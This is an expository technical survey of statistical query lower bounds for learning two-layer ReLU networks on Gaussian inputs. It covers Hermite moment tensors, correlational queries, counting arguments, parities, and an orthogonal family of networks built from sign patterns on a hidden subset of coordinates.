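# Statistical query lower bounds for learning two-layer neural networks whose neurons need not be near-orthogonal

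## Two-layer networks, Gaussian inputs and the learning problem

A two-layer neural network is a weighted sum of neurons, simple units that each depend on the input along only one direction. It is about the simplest model that still behaves like a neural network, and theorists use it to study how much computation it takes to find a function that imitates a network, given examples of its inputs and outputs. Part of the answer comes from statistical query lower bounds, which are proofs that any method that accesses its data only through approximate averages needs more than polynomial resources to learn certain families of networks. In the families that started the subject in 2020, many neurons point in almost the same direction as another neuron, and the output weights include both positive and negative values.

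Write $d$ for the dimension of the input and $k$ for the number of neurons. The network is

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i\,\varphi(w_i\cdot x).$$

The weight vector $w_i$ is the direction onto which neuron $i$ projects its input, the output weight $a_i$ is the real number that multiplies the neuron's output, and the activation $\varphi$ is a fixed nonlinear function of one variable. The most important activation here is the ReLU, $\varphi(z)=\max(0,z)$. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so we can move the length of each weight vector into its output weight and assume that every $w_i$ has length one. Names for this network vary. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (Goel, Gollakota and colleagues, 2020) calls it a one-layer network, while *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC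 Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2020) calls it a one-hidden-layer network. The lower bounds begin with these two papers, which appeared independently in June 2020.

### What the learner has to do

The learner receives independent examples $(x,y)$. The input $x$ is standard Gaussian, with $d$ independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1, and in the noise-free case the label is exactly $y=f(x)$ for an unknown network $f$. With high probability, the learner must return a function $h$ with small squared error, $\mathbf{E}[(h(x)-f(x))^2]\le\epsilon^2$. This is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, and $h$ need not be a small network. The Gaussian assumption favors the learner, because the input distribution is known in advance and is the same in every direction, so it cannot be chosen to make the problem hard. For arbitrary input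 distributions, Diakonikolas and colleagues note in their 2020 paper, the problem is NP-hard even for two neurons with positive output weights.

Some convention has to fix the scale of the error. With positive output weights one can ask for an error of $\epsilon$ times the size of $f$ itself. With mixed signs that is too much to ask, as Diakonikolas and Kane (2023), in *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials*, show with three neurons. Consider

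$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(v\cdot x)-\mathrm{ReLU}((u+v)\cdot x).$$

This function is zero whenever $u\cdot x$ and $v\cdot x$ have the same sign. For any fixed sample size, $u$ and $v$ can be so close that a learner may see only zeros. The usual remedy is to require $\sum_i|a_i|\le 1$ and measure the error in absolute terms.

Predicting well is a weaker requirement than recovering the weights. Suppose a network has three unit weight vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, each with output weight 1. The vectors sum to zero and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=z/2+|z|/2$, so the linear parts cancel and the network computes $\tfrac12\sum_i|w_i\cdot x|$. Negating all three vectors gives a network that computes the same function but has no weight vector in common with the first, so no amount of data could distinguish the two. Parameter recovery is therefore impossible without some assumption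 about the network, while PAC learning needs no such assumption because either set of vectors is an acceptable answer.

PAC learning also needs few examples if computing time is no concern. The learner can lay a fine grid over all possible weight vectors and output weights, then keep the candidate that best fits the examples. A ReLU never changes faster than its input, so moving a weight vector by a distance $\delta$ changes that neuron's output by at most $\delta$ in root mean square, and moving all of them by $\delta$ changes the network's output by at most $\delta\sum_i|a_i|\le\delta$. If the grid spacing is polynomial in $\epsilon/k$, some grid point therefore computes nearly the same function as $f$. The grid has roughly $(k/\epsilon)^{O(dk)}$ candidates, and the number of examples needed to test them all at once grows only with the logarithm of that count, about $dk\log(k/\epsilon)$,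 times a polynomial in $1/\epsilon$.

This takes time exponential in $dk$. A polynomial number of samples is enough to determine the function, so the difficulty is computational. How much time is needed when the output weights have mixed signs is still unknown. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) settles the case of positive output weights, but lists as open whether general ReLU networks without bias terms (constants added inside the neurons) can be learned in time polynomial in $d$, $k$ and $1/\epsilon$.

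### Hermite polynomials and the moment identity

Both the algorithms and the lower bounds rest on one way of taking such a network apart. Hermite polynomials do for the Gaussian distribution what sines and cosines do for periodic functions: they split a function into pieces that do not overlap. The first three are

$$h_0(z)=1,\qquad h_1(z)=z,\qquad h_2(z)=\frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt2}.$$

"Do not overlap" means that the product of two different polynomials $h_s$ and $h_t$ averages to zero when $z$ is a standard Gaussian. A standard Gaussian has $\mathbf{E}[z]=0$, $\mathbf{E}[z^2]=1$, $\mathbf{E}[z^3]=0$ and $\mathbf{E}[z^4]=3$, so $\mathbf{E}[h_0h_1]=\mathbf{E}[z]=0$, $\mathbf{E}[h_0h_2]$ is proportional to $\mathbf{E}[z^2]-1=0$, and $\mathbf{E}[h_1h_2]$ is proportional to $\mathbf{E}[z^3]-\mathbf{E}[z]=0$. The factor $1/\sqrt2$ gives $h_2$ a mean square of one, since $\mathbf{E}[(z^2-1)^2]=3-2+1=2$.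 Each higher-degree $h_t$ is built the same way, by subtracting from $z^t$ the part that lower degrees account for and rescaling. Any activation with finite mean square is a sum $\varphi(z)=\sum_t c_t h_t(z)$, with coefficients $c_t=\mathbf{E}[\varphi(z)h_t(z)]$.

Neurons read different directions, so one also needs to know how Hermite polynomials along two directions interact. For unit vectors $u$ and $v$,

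$$\mathbf{E}[h_s(u\cdot x)\,h_t(v\cdot x)]=\begin{cases}(u\cdot v)^t & \text{if } s=t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A short proof uses the series $\exp(rz-r^2/2)=\sum_t r^t h_t(z)/\sqrt{t!}$. We write the series for $z=u\cdot x$ with the variable $r$ and for $z=v\cdot x$ with the variable $q$, multiply the two, and average over $x$. The left side becomes $\exp(rq\,u\cdot v)$, whose expansion contains only terms with equal powers of $r$ and $q$, and comparing coefficients gives the formula.

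For a vector $w$, the tensor $w^{\otimes t}$ is the array of all $d^t$ products of $t$ entries of $w$. It is $w$ itself for $t=1$ and the matrix $ww^{\top}$ for $t=2$. The inner product of $u^{\otimes t}$ with $v^{\otimes t}$ is $(u\cdot v)^t$. The Hermite tensor $H_t(x)$ is the array of degree-$t$ polynomials in $x$ whose inner product with $v^{\otimes t}$ equals $h_t(v\cdot x)$ for every unit vector $v$. For example, $H_1(x)=x$ and $H_2(x)=(xx^{\top}-I)/\sqrt2$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The Hermite moment of degree $t$ is the average $M_t=\mathbf{E}[y\,H_t(x)]$, which a learner can estimate from examples.

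Now take a single neuron, $y=\varphi(w\cdot x)$. The inner product of $M_t$ with $v^{\otimes t}$ is $\mathbf{E}[\varphi(w\cdot x)h_t(v\cdot x)]$. Expand $\varphi$ in Hermite polynomials. Only the degree-$t$ term survives, and it contributes $c_t(w\cdot v)^t$, exactly the inner product of $c_t w^{\otimes t}$ with $v^{\otimes t}$. This holds for every $v$, and those inner products determine a symmetric tensor, so $M_t=c_t w^{\otimes t}$. Averages add, so for the whole network

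$$M_t=c_t\sum_{i=1}^{k}a_i\,w_i^{\otimes t}.$$

The same bookkeeping turns squared error into a statement about moments. For two networks with unit weight vectors, $f$ as above and $g$ with output weights $b_j$ and weight vectors $v_j$,

$$\mathbf{E}[(f-g)^2]=\sum_{t\ge0}c_t^2\,\Big\|\sum_i a_iw_i^{\otimes t}-\sum_j b_jv_j^{\otimes t}\Big\|^2,$$

where the norm squared is the sum of squared entries. Ge, Lee and Ma (2017), in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design*, derived this identity and read it as a description of training: minimising squared error amounts to matching infinitely many tensors at once with one set of weights. The degrees can pull against each other. A setting of the weights may match the degree-2 tensor and miss the degree-4 one, which is how Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains the bad local minima of the squared loss. In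 simulations by Ge and colleagues, stochastic gradient descent with as many neurons as the target got stuck at positive error even though every step used fresh examples.

For the ReLU the coefficients are explicit. The low ones are $c_0=1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and $c_1=1/2$. For $t\ge2$, Diakonikolas and Kane integrate by parts twice, which moves two derivatives onto the ReLU. Its second derivative is a spike at zero, so the integral collapses to a value at one point:

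$$c_t=\frac{h_{t-2}(0)}{\sqrt{2\pi\,t(t-1)}}.$$

Hermite polynomials of odd degree vanish at zero, so $c_t=0$ for every odd $t$ above 1. For every even $t$, $c_t$ is nonzero. Its numerator shrinks like $t^{-1/4}$ and its denominator grows like $t$, so $|c_t|$ decays slowly, at order $t^{-5/4}$.

The squares $c_0^2$, $c_1^2$ and $c_2^2$ sum to about 0.489 out of a total of 0.5, so degrees 0 to 2 account for nearly 98 percent of the mean square of one ReLU. Their share can be much smaller for a network, because the sums $\sum_i a_iw_i^{\otimes t}$ can cancel at low degree and survive at high degree, leaving only the terms with small coefficients.

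Those odd degrees are missing because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z/2$ plus the even function $|z|/2$. Diakonikolas and colleagues use this decomposition in their 2026 algorithm, which estimates the degree-1 moment $\mathbf{E}[yx]=\tfrac12\sum_i a_iw_i$ and subtracts the corresponding linear function from the labels, leaving $\tfrac12\sum_i a_i|w_i\cdot x|$. Reversing a weight vector does not change this remainder, so the algorithm then needs to find each direction only up to sign.

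### Two neurons in a plane

A small case shows what the first two moments reveal. Let $w_1=(\cos\alpha,\sin\alpha)$ and $w_2=(\cos\alpha,-\sin\alpha)$, two ReLU neurons at an angle $\alpha$ on either side of the horizontal axis, and let both output weights be 1. Then

$$M_1=(\cos\alpha,\,0),\qquad M_2=2c_2\begin{pmatrix}\cos^2\alpha&0\\0&\sin^2\alpha\end{pmatrix}.$$

The degree-1 moment points halfway between the neurons, and its length gives the angle $\alpha$ if the learner knows the output weights. The degree-2 moment is a matrix whose eigenvectors lie along the two axes, and in general neither axis is a neuron. A different network, with neurons along the axes and output weights $2\cos^2\alpha$ and $2\sin^2\alpha$, has the same degree-2 moment. If the activation is quadratic, no higher-degree moment distinguishes the two networks, so *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*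 (2025) replaces arbitrary weight vectors with orthogonal ones without loss of generality.

The degree-2 moment does give the plane spanned by the two neurons. In a thousand-dimensional space, the moment matrix is zero in the 998 directions perpendicular to them. A learner who finds the plane has only a two-dimensional problem left.

Now change the second output weight to $-1$. The moments become

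$$M_1=(0,\,\sin\alpha),\qquad M_2=c_2\sin 2\alpha\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

As $\alpha$ goes to zero, both moments vanish, but so does the network, because it is the difference of two nearly equal functions. As $\alpha$ approaches 90 degrees, the degree-2 moment vanishes while the network stays large, because the neurons become opposite and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z$. This can happen only because the output weights have mixed signs. If they were all positive, $\sum_i a_i(w_i\cdot v)^2$ would be positive for every direction $v$ that overlaps any neuron. In this example the network can still be detected from its degree-1 moment. The lower-bound constructions use more neurons to cancel more moments.

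### Near-orthogonality as an assumption

The coherence of a network, written $\rho$, is the largest value of $|w_i\cdot w_j|$ over pairs of different neurons. It is 0 when the weight vectors are orthogonal and approaches 1 when two of them point in nearly the same or opposite directions. "Near-orthogonal" means $\rho$ is close to 0. Independent random directions in high dimension are near-orthogonal with high probability, provided there are not too many.

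Early guarantees assumed near-orthogonal or at least linearly independent weight vectors because the algorithms estimated a moment tensor and tried to split it into its terms $a_iw_i^{\otimes t}$. Most tensor problems are NP-hard, as noted in *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks* (2017), and a tensor can be split efficiently only under further conditions, usually linear independence. Small inner products between the weight vectors also help keep the terms from cancelling. Two terms have inner product $a_ia_j(w_i\cdot w_j)^t$, which shrinks as $t$ grows if $w_i\cdot w_j$ is small. *On the Connection Between Learning Two-Layers Neural Networks and Tensor Decomposition* (2018) uses this to keep the moment tensor from vanishing. Ge and colleagues required linearly independent weight vectors, hence $k\le d$, and positive output weights. Such algorithms become less efficient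 as the vectors come closer to being dependent. Later work that doesn't use tensor methods still makes this kind of assumption. For example, *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) proves its guarantees for gradient descent on targets with orthogonal neurons.

The PAC problem itself gives no reason for such a condition. The grid argument works for any directions, and a learner that only has to predict does not need the weight vectors to be unique. But in 2020, according to Diakonikolas and colleagues, nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm that worked without a condition on the directions, even for three ReLU neurons with positive output weights, a problem posed in 2017. Goel and colleagues observed that the existing positive results needed sufficiently orthogonal weight vectors, positive output weights, or both. It was unclear whether efficient learning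 required these assumptions or whether a better algorithm could remove them.

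## Statistical queries and how a lower bound is proved

To show that learning needs an assumption such as near-orthogonality, one has to rule out even algorithms that nobody has thought of yet. Nobody can do this for all efficient algorithms without relying on unproven conjectures. The lower bounds of 2020 instead apply only to learners that use their examples in a restricted way, and for those learners a counting argument is enough.

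Kearns introduced the restriction in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (1993, journal version 1998) to design learning algorithms that tolerate mislabelled examples. The learner cannot see individual examples and receives only approximate averages over the whole distribution.

### The oracle and its tolerance

A statistical query (SQ) consists of a function $q(x,y)$ with values between $-1$ and $1$ and a tolerance $\tau>0$. An oracle answers with a number $v$ that satisfies

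$$\big|\,v-\mathbf{E}[q(x,y)]\,\big|\le\tau.$$

Any such number is a valid answer, including the least helpful one. The learner may choose each query based on the earlier answers, and at the end it returns a function $h$.

An algorithm can simulate the oracle by averaging $q$ over ordinary examples. The average over $m$ independent examples typically differs from the true mean by about $1/\sqrt m$, so one query takes about $1/\tau^2$ examples. To answer all $Q$ queries within tolerance with probability $1-\delta$, *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) gives $O(\log(Q/\delta)/\tau^2)$ examples per query. A learner that makes polynomially many queries, each easy to evaluate and with a tolerance no smaller than an inverse polynomial, can therefore be converted into a polynomial-time algorithm that uses ordinary examples.

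Many familiar methods work with averages over the data. Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques*, list principal component analysis, k-means, simulated annealing and gradient methods for convex optimization, among others. The only algorithm they knew of that provably has no statistical query counterpart was Gaussian elimination over a finite field.

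The limit on the size of $q$ matters because a single unbounded query can reveal a function's values on nearly all bit strings, as Szörényi points out in *Characterizing Statistical Query Learning* (2009). The learner weights the inputs by rapidly growing powers of 2, so that the answer encodes these values in one number. The proofs below need only that $q$ has mean square at most 1, which is true of every function with values between $-1$ and $1$.

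### Correlational queries and the squared loss

A correlational statistical query (CSQ) asks for an average of the form $\mathbf{E}[y\,g(x)]$, where the label enters only as a factor. If every label is $1$ or $-1$, this is hardly a restriction, because any $q$ splits as

$$q(x,y)=\frac{q(x,1)+q(x,-1)}{2}+y\,\frac{q(x,1)-q(x,-1)}{2}.$$

The first part does not involve the label, so a learner who knows the input distribution can compute its average without a query. A correlational query gives the average of the second part. Reyzin credits this observation to Bshouty and Feldman (2002).

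The same split shows why such learners tolerate noise. Suppose each label flips independently with probability $\eta<1/2$. The flips do not change the first part, and they multiply every correlation $\mathbf{E}[y\,g(x)]$ by $1-2\eta$. A learner that knows $\eta$ can undo this by dividing by $1-2\eta$, but it needs about $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many examples.

The output of a two-layer network is a real number, so the restriction to correlational queries excludes some statistical queries, such as $\mathbf{E}[y^2g(x)]$. A later section covers queries that use the label nonlinearly.

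Correlational queries deserve attention of their own because gradient descent on the squared loss needs nothing else. Let $h_\theta$ be the model in training, with $p$ adjustable parameters $\theta$, and let $L(\theta)=\mathbf{E}[(h_\theta(x)-y)^2]$. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla L(\theta)=2\,\mathbf{E}\big[h_\theta(x)\,\nabla_\theta h_\theta(x)\big]-2\,\mathbf{E}\big[y\,\nabla_\theta h_\theta(x)\big].$$

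The first term doesn't involve the label, so the learner can compute it from its own model and the Gaussian distribution of $x$, without labelled data. The second term is a list of $p$ averages, each of the label times a function of $x$. Each average is a correlational query with $g=\partial h_\theta/\partial\theta_j$, where $g$ is rescaled if its mean square exceeds 1. Training for $T$ steps therefore takes $pT$ queries, which is $10^{12}$ for a million parameters and a million steps.

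This calculation requires only that $h_\theta$ be differentiable. The model may be far wider or deeper than the target network, so a lower bound against correlational queries applies to gradient descent on every architecture of polynomial size, as Goel and colleagues emphasize.

The formula uses the exact gradient, but the oracle's answers contain errors. Zhao handles these errors for a version of gradient descent that adds Gaussian noise to every step. If the oracle's error shifts a step by much less than the standard deviation of the noise, the shifted and unshifted steps have almost the same distribution. We can then couple a run that uses oracle answers to a run that uses exact gradients so that the two nearly always coincide. Stochastic gradient descent on single examples is not a statistical query method, and a later section covers it.

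### How many functions one answer rules out

Write $\langle f,g\rangle=\mathbf{E}[f(x)g(x)]$ and $\|f\|^2=\langle f,f\rangle$. Suppose the target is one of $M$ functions $f_1,\dots,f_M$, each of norm 1, with $\langle f_i,f_j\rangle=0$ whenever $i\ne j$. The learner knows the list and only has to find out which function produced the labels.

Take any query $g$ with $\|g\|\le1$ and let $c_i=\langle f_i,g\rangle$ be the exact answer if the target is $f_i$. Because the $f_i$ are orthogonal and have norm 1,

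$$0\le\Big\|g-\sum_i c_if_i\Big\|^2=\|g\|^2-\sum_i c_i^2,$$

and so $\sum_i c_i^2\le1$. Every $i$ with $|c_i|>\tau$ contributes more than $\tau^2$ to this sum, which leaves room for at most $1/\tau^2$ of them.

Now let the oracle answer "zero" to everything. That answer is legal for every target whose correlation with the query is at most $\tau$ in absolute value, so it rules out at most $1/\tau^2$ functions. After $Q$ queries at least $M-Q/\tau^2$ candidates are left. If two are left, the learner cannot tell them apart, and $\|f_i-f_j\|^2=2$, so whatever $h$ it returns lies at distance at least $1/\sqrt2$ from one of them. A learner that guarantees an error below $1/\sqrt2$ must therefore make more than

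$$(M-2)\,\tau^2$$

queries. With $M=10^{12}$ and $\tau=10^{-3}$, for example, one answer removes at most a million functions and the learner needs about a million queries.

Adaptive queries do not help, since a deterministic learner that receives only zeros makes a sequence of queries fixed in advance. Randomness helps very little. If the target is drawn at random from the list and the oracle returns zero whenever its tolerance allows, a learner with $Q=M\tau^2/10$ queries has at most a one in ten chance of making a query that rules out the target. If it makes no such query, its final $h$ does not depend on the target, and at most one function on the list lies closer to $h$ than $1/\sqrt2$.

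The count is also close to the best possible. The sum of $m$ members of the family, divided by $\sqrt m$, has norm 1 and correlation $1/\sqrt m$ with each of them. If $m$ is slightly below $1/\tau^2$, this correlation exceeds $\tau$, so a zero answer rules out all $m$ functions. A learner can split the family into blocks of about this size and test one block per query. Szörényi uses such blocks to show that the lower bound is nearly tight.

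If the functions are orthogonal and all have squared norm $\beta$ instead of 1, the same argument gives $\sum_i c_i^2\le\beta$, so one answer rules out at most $\beta/\tau^2$ of them. Smaller functions are harder to detect, but a learner that returns the constant zero also has a smaller error on them, $\sqrt\beta$. A convincing hard family therefore needs a lower bound on the norms as well as a large $M$.

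### Small correlations and statistical dimension

Exact orthogonality is more than the argument requires. Suppose the norms are at most 1 and $|\langle f_i,f_j\rangle|\le\gamma$ for all pairs. Let $A$ be the set of functions that a zero answer rules out, let $m$ be its size, and let $s_i=\pm1$ be the sign of $\langle f_i,g\rangle$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$m\tau<\Big\langle g,\sum_{i\in A}s_if_i\Big\rangle\le\Big\|\sum_{i\in A}s_if_i\Big\|\le\sqrt{m+m^2\gamma}.$$

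Squaring and dividing by $m^2$ gives $\tau^2<1/m+\gamma$. If $\tau^2>\gamma$, one answer rules out fewer than $1/(\tau^2-\gamma)$ functions, so ruling out the whole family takes more than $M(\tau^2-\gamma)$ queries. This lower bound grows in proportion to the family size $M$, but the argument works only for tolerances above $\sqrt\gamma$, so smaller correlations extend it to smaller tolerances.

This short proof is essentially due to Szörényi, who treats positive and negative correlations separately and takes $\gamma=1/M$, which gives $(M\tau^2-1)/2$ queries. Blum, Furst and colleagues gave the first general bound of this kind, with a much longer proof, in *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* (1994). They defined the statistical query dimension of a class as the largest $M$ for which it contains $M$ functions with pairwise correlations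 at most $1/M^3$. They proved that with tolerance at least $M^{-1/3}$, a learner needs at least $M^{1/3}/2$ queries even to do slightly better than guessing.

They also proved, conversely, that a class of functions with values $\pm1$ can be weakly learned by statistical queries if it has no large nearly uncorrelated family. Take a nearly uncorrelated family to which no other function in the class can be added. The target must correlate noticeably with some member, since otherwise it could be added. The learner queries the target's correlation with each member in turn and returns the first member whose correlation is noticeable, or its negative if the correlation is negative. This takes $M$ queries of tolerance $1/(3M^3)$.

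A bound on every pair can be too strict. A family may contain a few pairs of strongly correlated functions and still be hard to learn, because no large part of it is correlated on the whole. Feldman and colleagues developed a statistical dimension that allows for this. In the form that Goel and colleagues use, the average correlation of a finite set $S$ of functions is

$$\operatorname{avg}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|^2}\sum_{f,f'\in S}|\langle f,f'\rangle|,$$

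where the sum includes the pairs with $f=f'$. The statistical dimension of a family $\mathcal C$ at threshold $\gamma$ is the largest number $N$ such that every subset $S$ with at least $|\mathcal C|/N$ members has $\operatorname{avg}(S)\le\gamma$.

The proof barely changes. If $S$ is the set that a zero answer rules out at tolerance $\tau=\sqrt\gamma$, Cauchy–Schwarz gives $|S|\tau<|S|\sqrt{\operatorname{avg}(S)}$, hence $\operatorname{avg}(S)>\gamma$. By the definition of $N$, $S$ has fewer than $|\mathcal C|/N$ members. So if every function in the family has norm greater than the permitted error $\epsilon$, a learner restricted to correlational queries needs on the order of $N$ queries. In an orthogonal family of $M$ functions with norm 1, a subset of $m$ functions has average correlation $1/m$, so $N=M\gamma=M\tau^2$, which matches the earlier count.

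### Parities

The oldest example has bits as inputs. Let $x$ be uniform on $\{-1,1\}^d$, and for each set $T$ of coordinates define the parity

$$\chi_T(x)=\prod_{i\in T}x_i.$$

There are $2^d$ parities. The product $\chi_S\chi_T$ is the parity of the coordinates that lie in exactly one of the two sets, and it averages to zero unless $S=T$. The parities are therefore orthogonal with norm 1, so by the counting lemma, a learner needs more than $(2^d-2)\tau^2$ queries. For $d=100$ and $\tau=10^{-6}$, this is about $10^{18}$ queries. Since the labels are $\pm1$ and the input distribution is known, the bound holds for all statistical queries, not only correlational ones.

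Kearns had proved the exponential bound differently, and his proof shows how little information an answer contains. For any fixed yes-or-no property of a labelled example, the probability that an example has the property depends on the parity. When the parity is drawn at random, the variance of this probability is at most $2^{-(d+2)}$, so the learner could almost always have predicted the answer without asking.

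With the examples themselves in hand, the problem is easy. Write $x_i=(-1)^{z_i}$ and $y=(-1)^b$ with bits $z_i$ and $b$, and describe $T$ by a vector $c$ of $d$ bits. Then each example is a linear equation

$$c\cdot z=b\pmod 2$$

in the $d$ unknown bits of $c$. Slightly more than $d$ random examples determine $c$ with high probability, and Gaussian elimination finds it in about $d^3$ steps, or a million steps for $d=100$. Each new independent equation halves the number of candidates, whereas an average at moderate tolerance hardly touches them.

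Elimination needs perfect labels because it adds equations together. If a constant fraction of the labels are wrong, the errors accumulate until the sums are useless. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2003), found an algorithm for noisy parities that is only slightly faster than exponential. It runs in polynomial time when the parity involves only the first $O(\log d\log\log d)$ bits. Statistical queries cannot learn this class efficiently, so efficient learning from noisy labels does not guarantee an efficient statistical query algorithm.

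Even parities of $\log_2 d$ coordinates are hard to learn with statistical queries. Their number grows faster than any polynomial in $d$; for $d=1000$, there are more than $10^{23}$ parities of ten coordinates. Each has a truth table with only about $d$ rows, so a decision tree of polynomial size can compute it. Blum, Furst and colleagues concluded that statistical queries cannot learn polynomial-size decision trees efficiently. A similar proof for neural networks likewise requires a superpolynomial number of functions, each computed by a small network, that are nearly orthogonal over Gaussian inputs.

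### From queries to running time

A bound of the form "many queries or a very small tolerance" implies a lower bound on running time, because each query takes at least one step and estimating its answer takes about $1/\tau^2$ examples. For an orthogonal family of $M$ functions with norm 1, the learner needs at least about $M\tau^2$ queries. If $\tau$ is at most $M^{-1/4}$, estimating the answer to a single query takes at least about $\sqrt M$ examples. If $\tau$ is larger, the learner needs at least about $\sqrt M$ queries. The running time is therefore at least of order $\sqrt M$, which is superpolynomial whenever $M$ is, even if the learner reuses the same examples for all its queries.

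Diakonikolas and colleagues show that a learner for ReLU networks must either use tolerance $d^{-\Omega(k)}$ or make $2^{d^{\Omega(1)}}$ queries, where $\Omega(k)$ means at least a constant times $k$. They interpret the first case as requiring $d^{\Omega(k)}$ examples for one query, and therefore at least that much time, and the second as requiring exponential time.

Counting $1/\tau^2$ examples per query is a convention based on a typical query. A property that almost no example has, for instance, takes fewer examples to estimate to the same tolerance, and Feldman and colleagues define a stronger oracle that accounts for this. The two oracles differ only by small polynomial factors, so the change cannot turn a superpolynomial bound into a polynomial one. The convention is also consistent with the grid argument of the previous section, which shows that polynomially many examples determine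 a network. A large count here is the number of examples needed to learn the target from averages, and an algorithm that uses examples in another way may need far fewer.

The lower bound holds unconditionally for statistical query algorithms. The proof counts queries and does not rely on assumptions about P and NP or cryptography, so the bound applies even to a learner with unlimited computing power between queries. It does not apply to algorithms outside this class, and one such algorithm easily learns noise-free parities despite their statistical query lower bound.

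## The first hard family: sign patterns on a hidden subset of coordinates

Goel and colleagues remark that it is unclear how to embed parities in a problem with Gaussian inputs. They instead obtain a large orthogonal family by building networks of ReLU or sigmoid neurons without bias terms. Each network's output changes sign in the same way as a parity.

### The construction

Choose a set $S$ of $s$ of the $d$ coordinates, and write $x_S$ for the part of the input that lies in $S$. There are $2^s$ ways to give each of these coordinates a sign, and the network has one neuron for each sign pattern $z$. The neuron's weight vector is $z/\sqrt s$ on the coordinates in $S$ and zero elsewhere. Its output weight is the product of its signs, $\chi(z)=z_1z_2\cdots z_s$. The network is therefore

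$$f_S(x)=\sum_{z\in\{-1,1\}^s}\chi(z)\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{z\cdot x_S}{\sqrt s}\right).$$

The network has $k=2^s$ neurons with weight vectors of length 1. Half of the output weights are $+1$ and half are $-1$. The learner knows $s$ and $\varphi$ and has to find $S$ among $\binom ds$ possibilities.

These weight vectors are far from orthogonal. Each pattern $z$ appears together with its opposite $-z$, so the coherence is 1. If we count opposite vectors as one direction, there are still 512 directions in a ten-dimensional subspace for $s=10$, and two patterns that differ in a single sign have inner product 0.8.

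### Two coordinates

For $s=2$ and $S=\{1,2\}$ there are four neurons. The patterns $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ have output weight $+1$, while $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ have output weight $-1$. With ReLU neurons, each opposite pair combines into an absolute value, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-u)=|u|$. This gives

$$f_S(x)=\frac{|x_1+x_2|-|x_1-x_2|}{\sqrt2}=\sqrt2\,\operatorname{sign}(x_1x_2)\,\min(|x_1|,|x_2|).$$

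The second equality holds because the larger of the two absolute values is $|x_1|+|x_2|$ and the smaller is $\bigl||x_1|-|x_2|\bigr|$. The first term is larger exactly when $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign. So the sign of the label is the parity of the two input signs, and its size depends only on $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$.

Suppose the learner suspects that the first coordinate matters and queries $\mathbf{E}[y\,g(x_1)]$ for some function $g$. The exact answer is zero for every $g$ because, whatever the value of $x_1$, positive and negative values of $x_2$ are equally likely and their contributions cancel. A query that involves both coordinates can succeed, since the average of $y\,x_1x_2$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. With $d=1000$ there are only 499,500 pairs to try, so the case $s=2$ is easy. Larger subsets are harder because there are many more candidates.

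### Why different subsets give orthogonal functions

For any coordinate $i$ in $S$, flipping the sign of $x_i$ has the same effect inside the neurons as flipping $z_i$. Since the sum runs over all sign patterns, the flip permutes the neurons' outputs, and each output is now multiplied by the output weight of a pattern that differs from the old one in exactly one sign. That weight is the negative of the old one, so $f_S$ changes sign. If $i$ is not in $S$, the flip leaves $f_S$ unchanged.

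Now let $S$ and $T$ be different subsets of the same size. Some coordinate $i$ belongs to $S$ but not to $T$. Flipping $x_i$ turns the product $f_Sf_T$ into $-f_Sf_T$, while the Gaussian distribution of $x$ stays the same. Hence

$$\mathbf{E}[f_S(x)f_T(x)]=-\mathbf{E}[f_S(x)f_T(x)]=0.$$

Two networks from this family are exactly orthogonal even if their subsets share all but one coordinate. The proof works for any activation and any input distribution that is symmetric under sign flips, such as the uniform distribution on a sphere or on $\{-1,1\}^d$. For inputs in $\{-1,1\}^d$, flipping the negative coordinates one at a time shows that $f_S$ is a constant times the parity of $S$, so this case recovers the parities of the previous section.

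The flip also generalizes the two-coordinate example. If a function $g$ ignores at least one coordinate of $S$, its correlation with $f_S$ is zero. A learner that has correctly guessed nine of the ten coordinates in $S$ gets no confirmation from a query that uses only those nine, so it cannot find $S$ one coordinate at a time.

Many other functions of a few hidden coordinates are easier. For inputs in $\{-1,1\}^d$, a learner can find the coordinates of $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ one after another, because each term adds one new coordinate to those already known. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) defines the leap of a function as the largest number of new coordinates that a learner must identify in a single step, when it finds them in the best order. The sum above has leap 1, while a parity of $s$ coordinates has leap $s$, because a learner can't make partial progress by finding only some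 of them. For a fixed function applied to an unknown subset of coordinates, the paper proves that correlational learners need on the order of $\tau^2d^{\,\text{leap}}$ queries of tolerance $\tau$.

### Which activations give nonzero functions

Orthogonality would be worthless if the functions were zero, and for some activations they are. The moment identity shows when this happens. For the network $f_S$,

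$$M_t=\frac{c_t}{s^{t/2}}\sum_z\chi(z)\,z^{\otimes t}.$$

Each entry of this tensor corresponds to a list of $t$ coordinates. In the sum over $z$, the entry is $2^s$ if every coordinate of $S$ appears in the list an odd number of times and no other coordinate appears. Otherwise it is zero. For a nonzero entry, $t$ is a sum of $s$ odd positive numbers, so $t\ge s$ and $t$ has the same parity as $s$. All Hermite moments of degree below $s$ therefore vanish, and the network is nonzero exactly when the activation has a nonzero Hermite coefficient $c_t$ for some such $t$.

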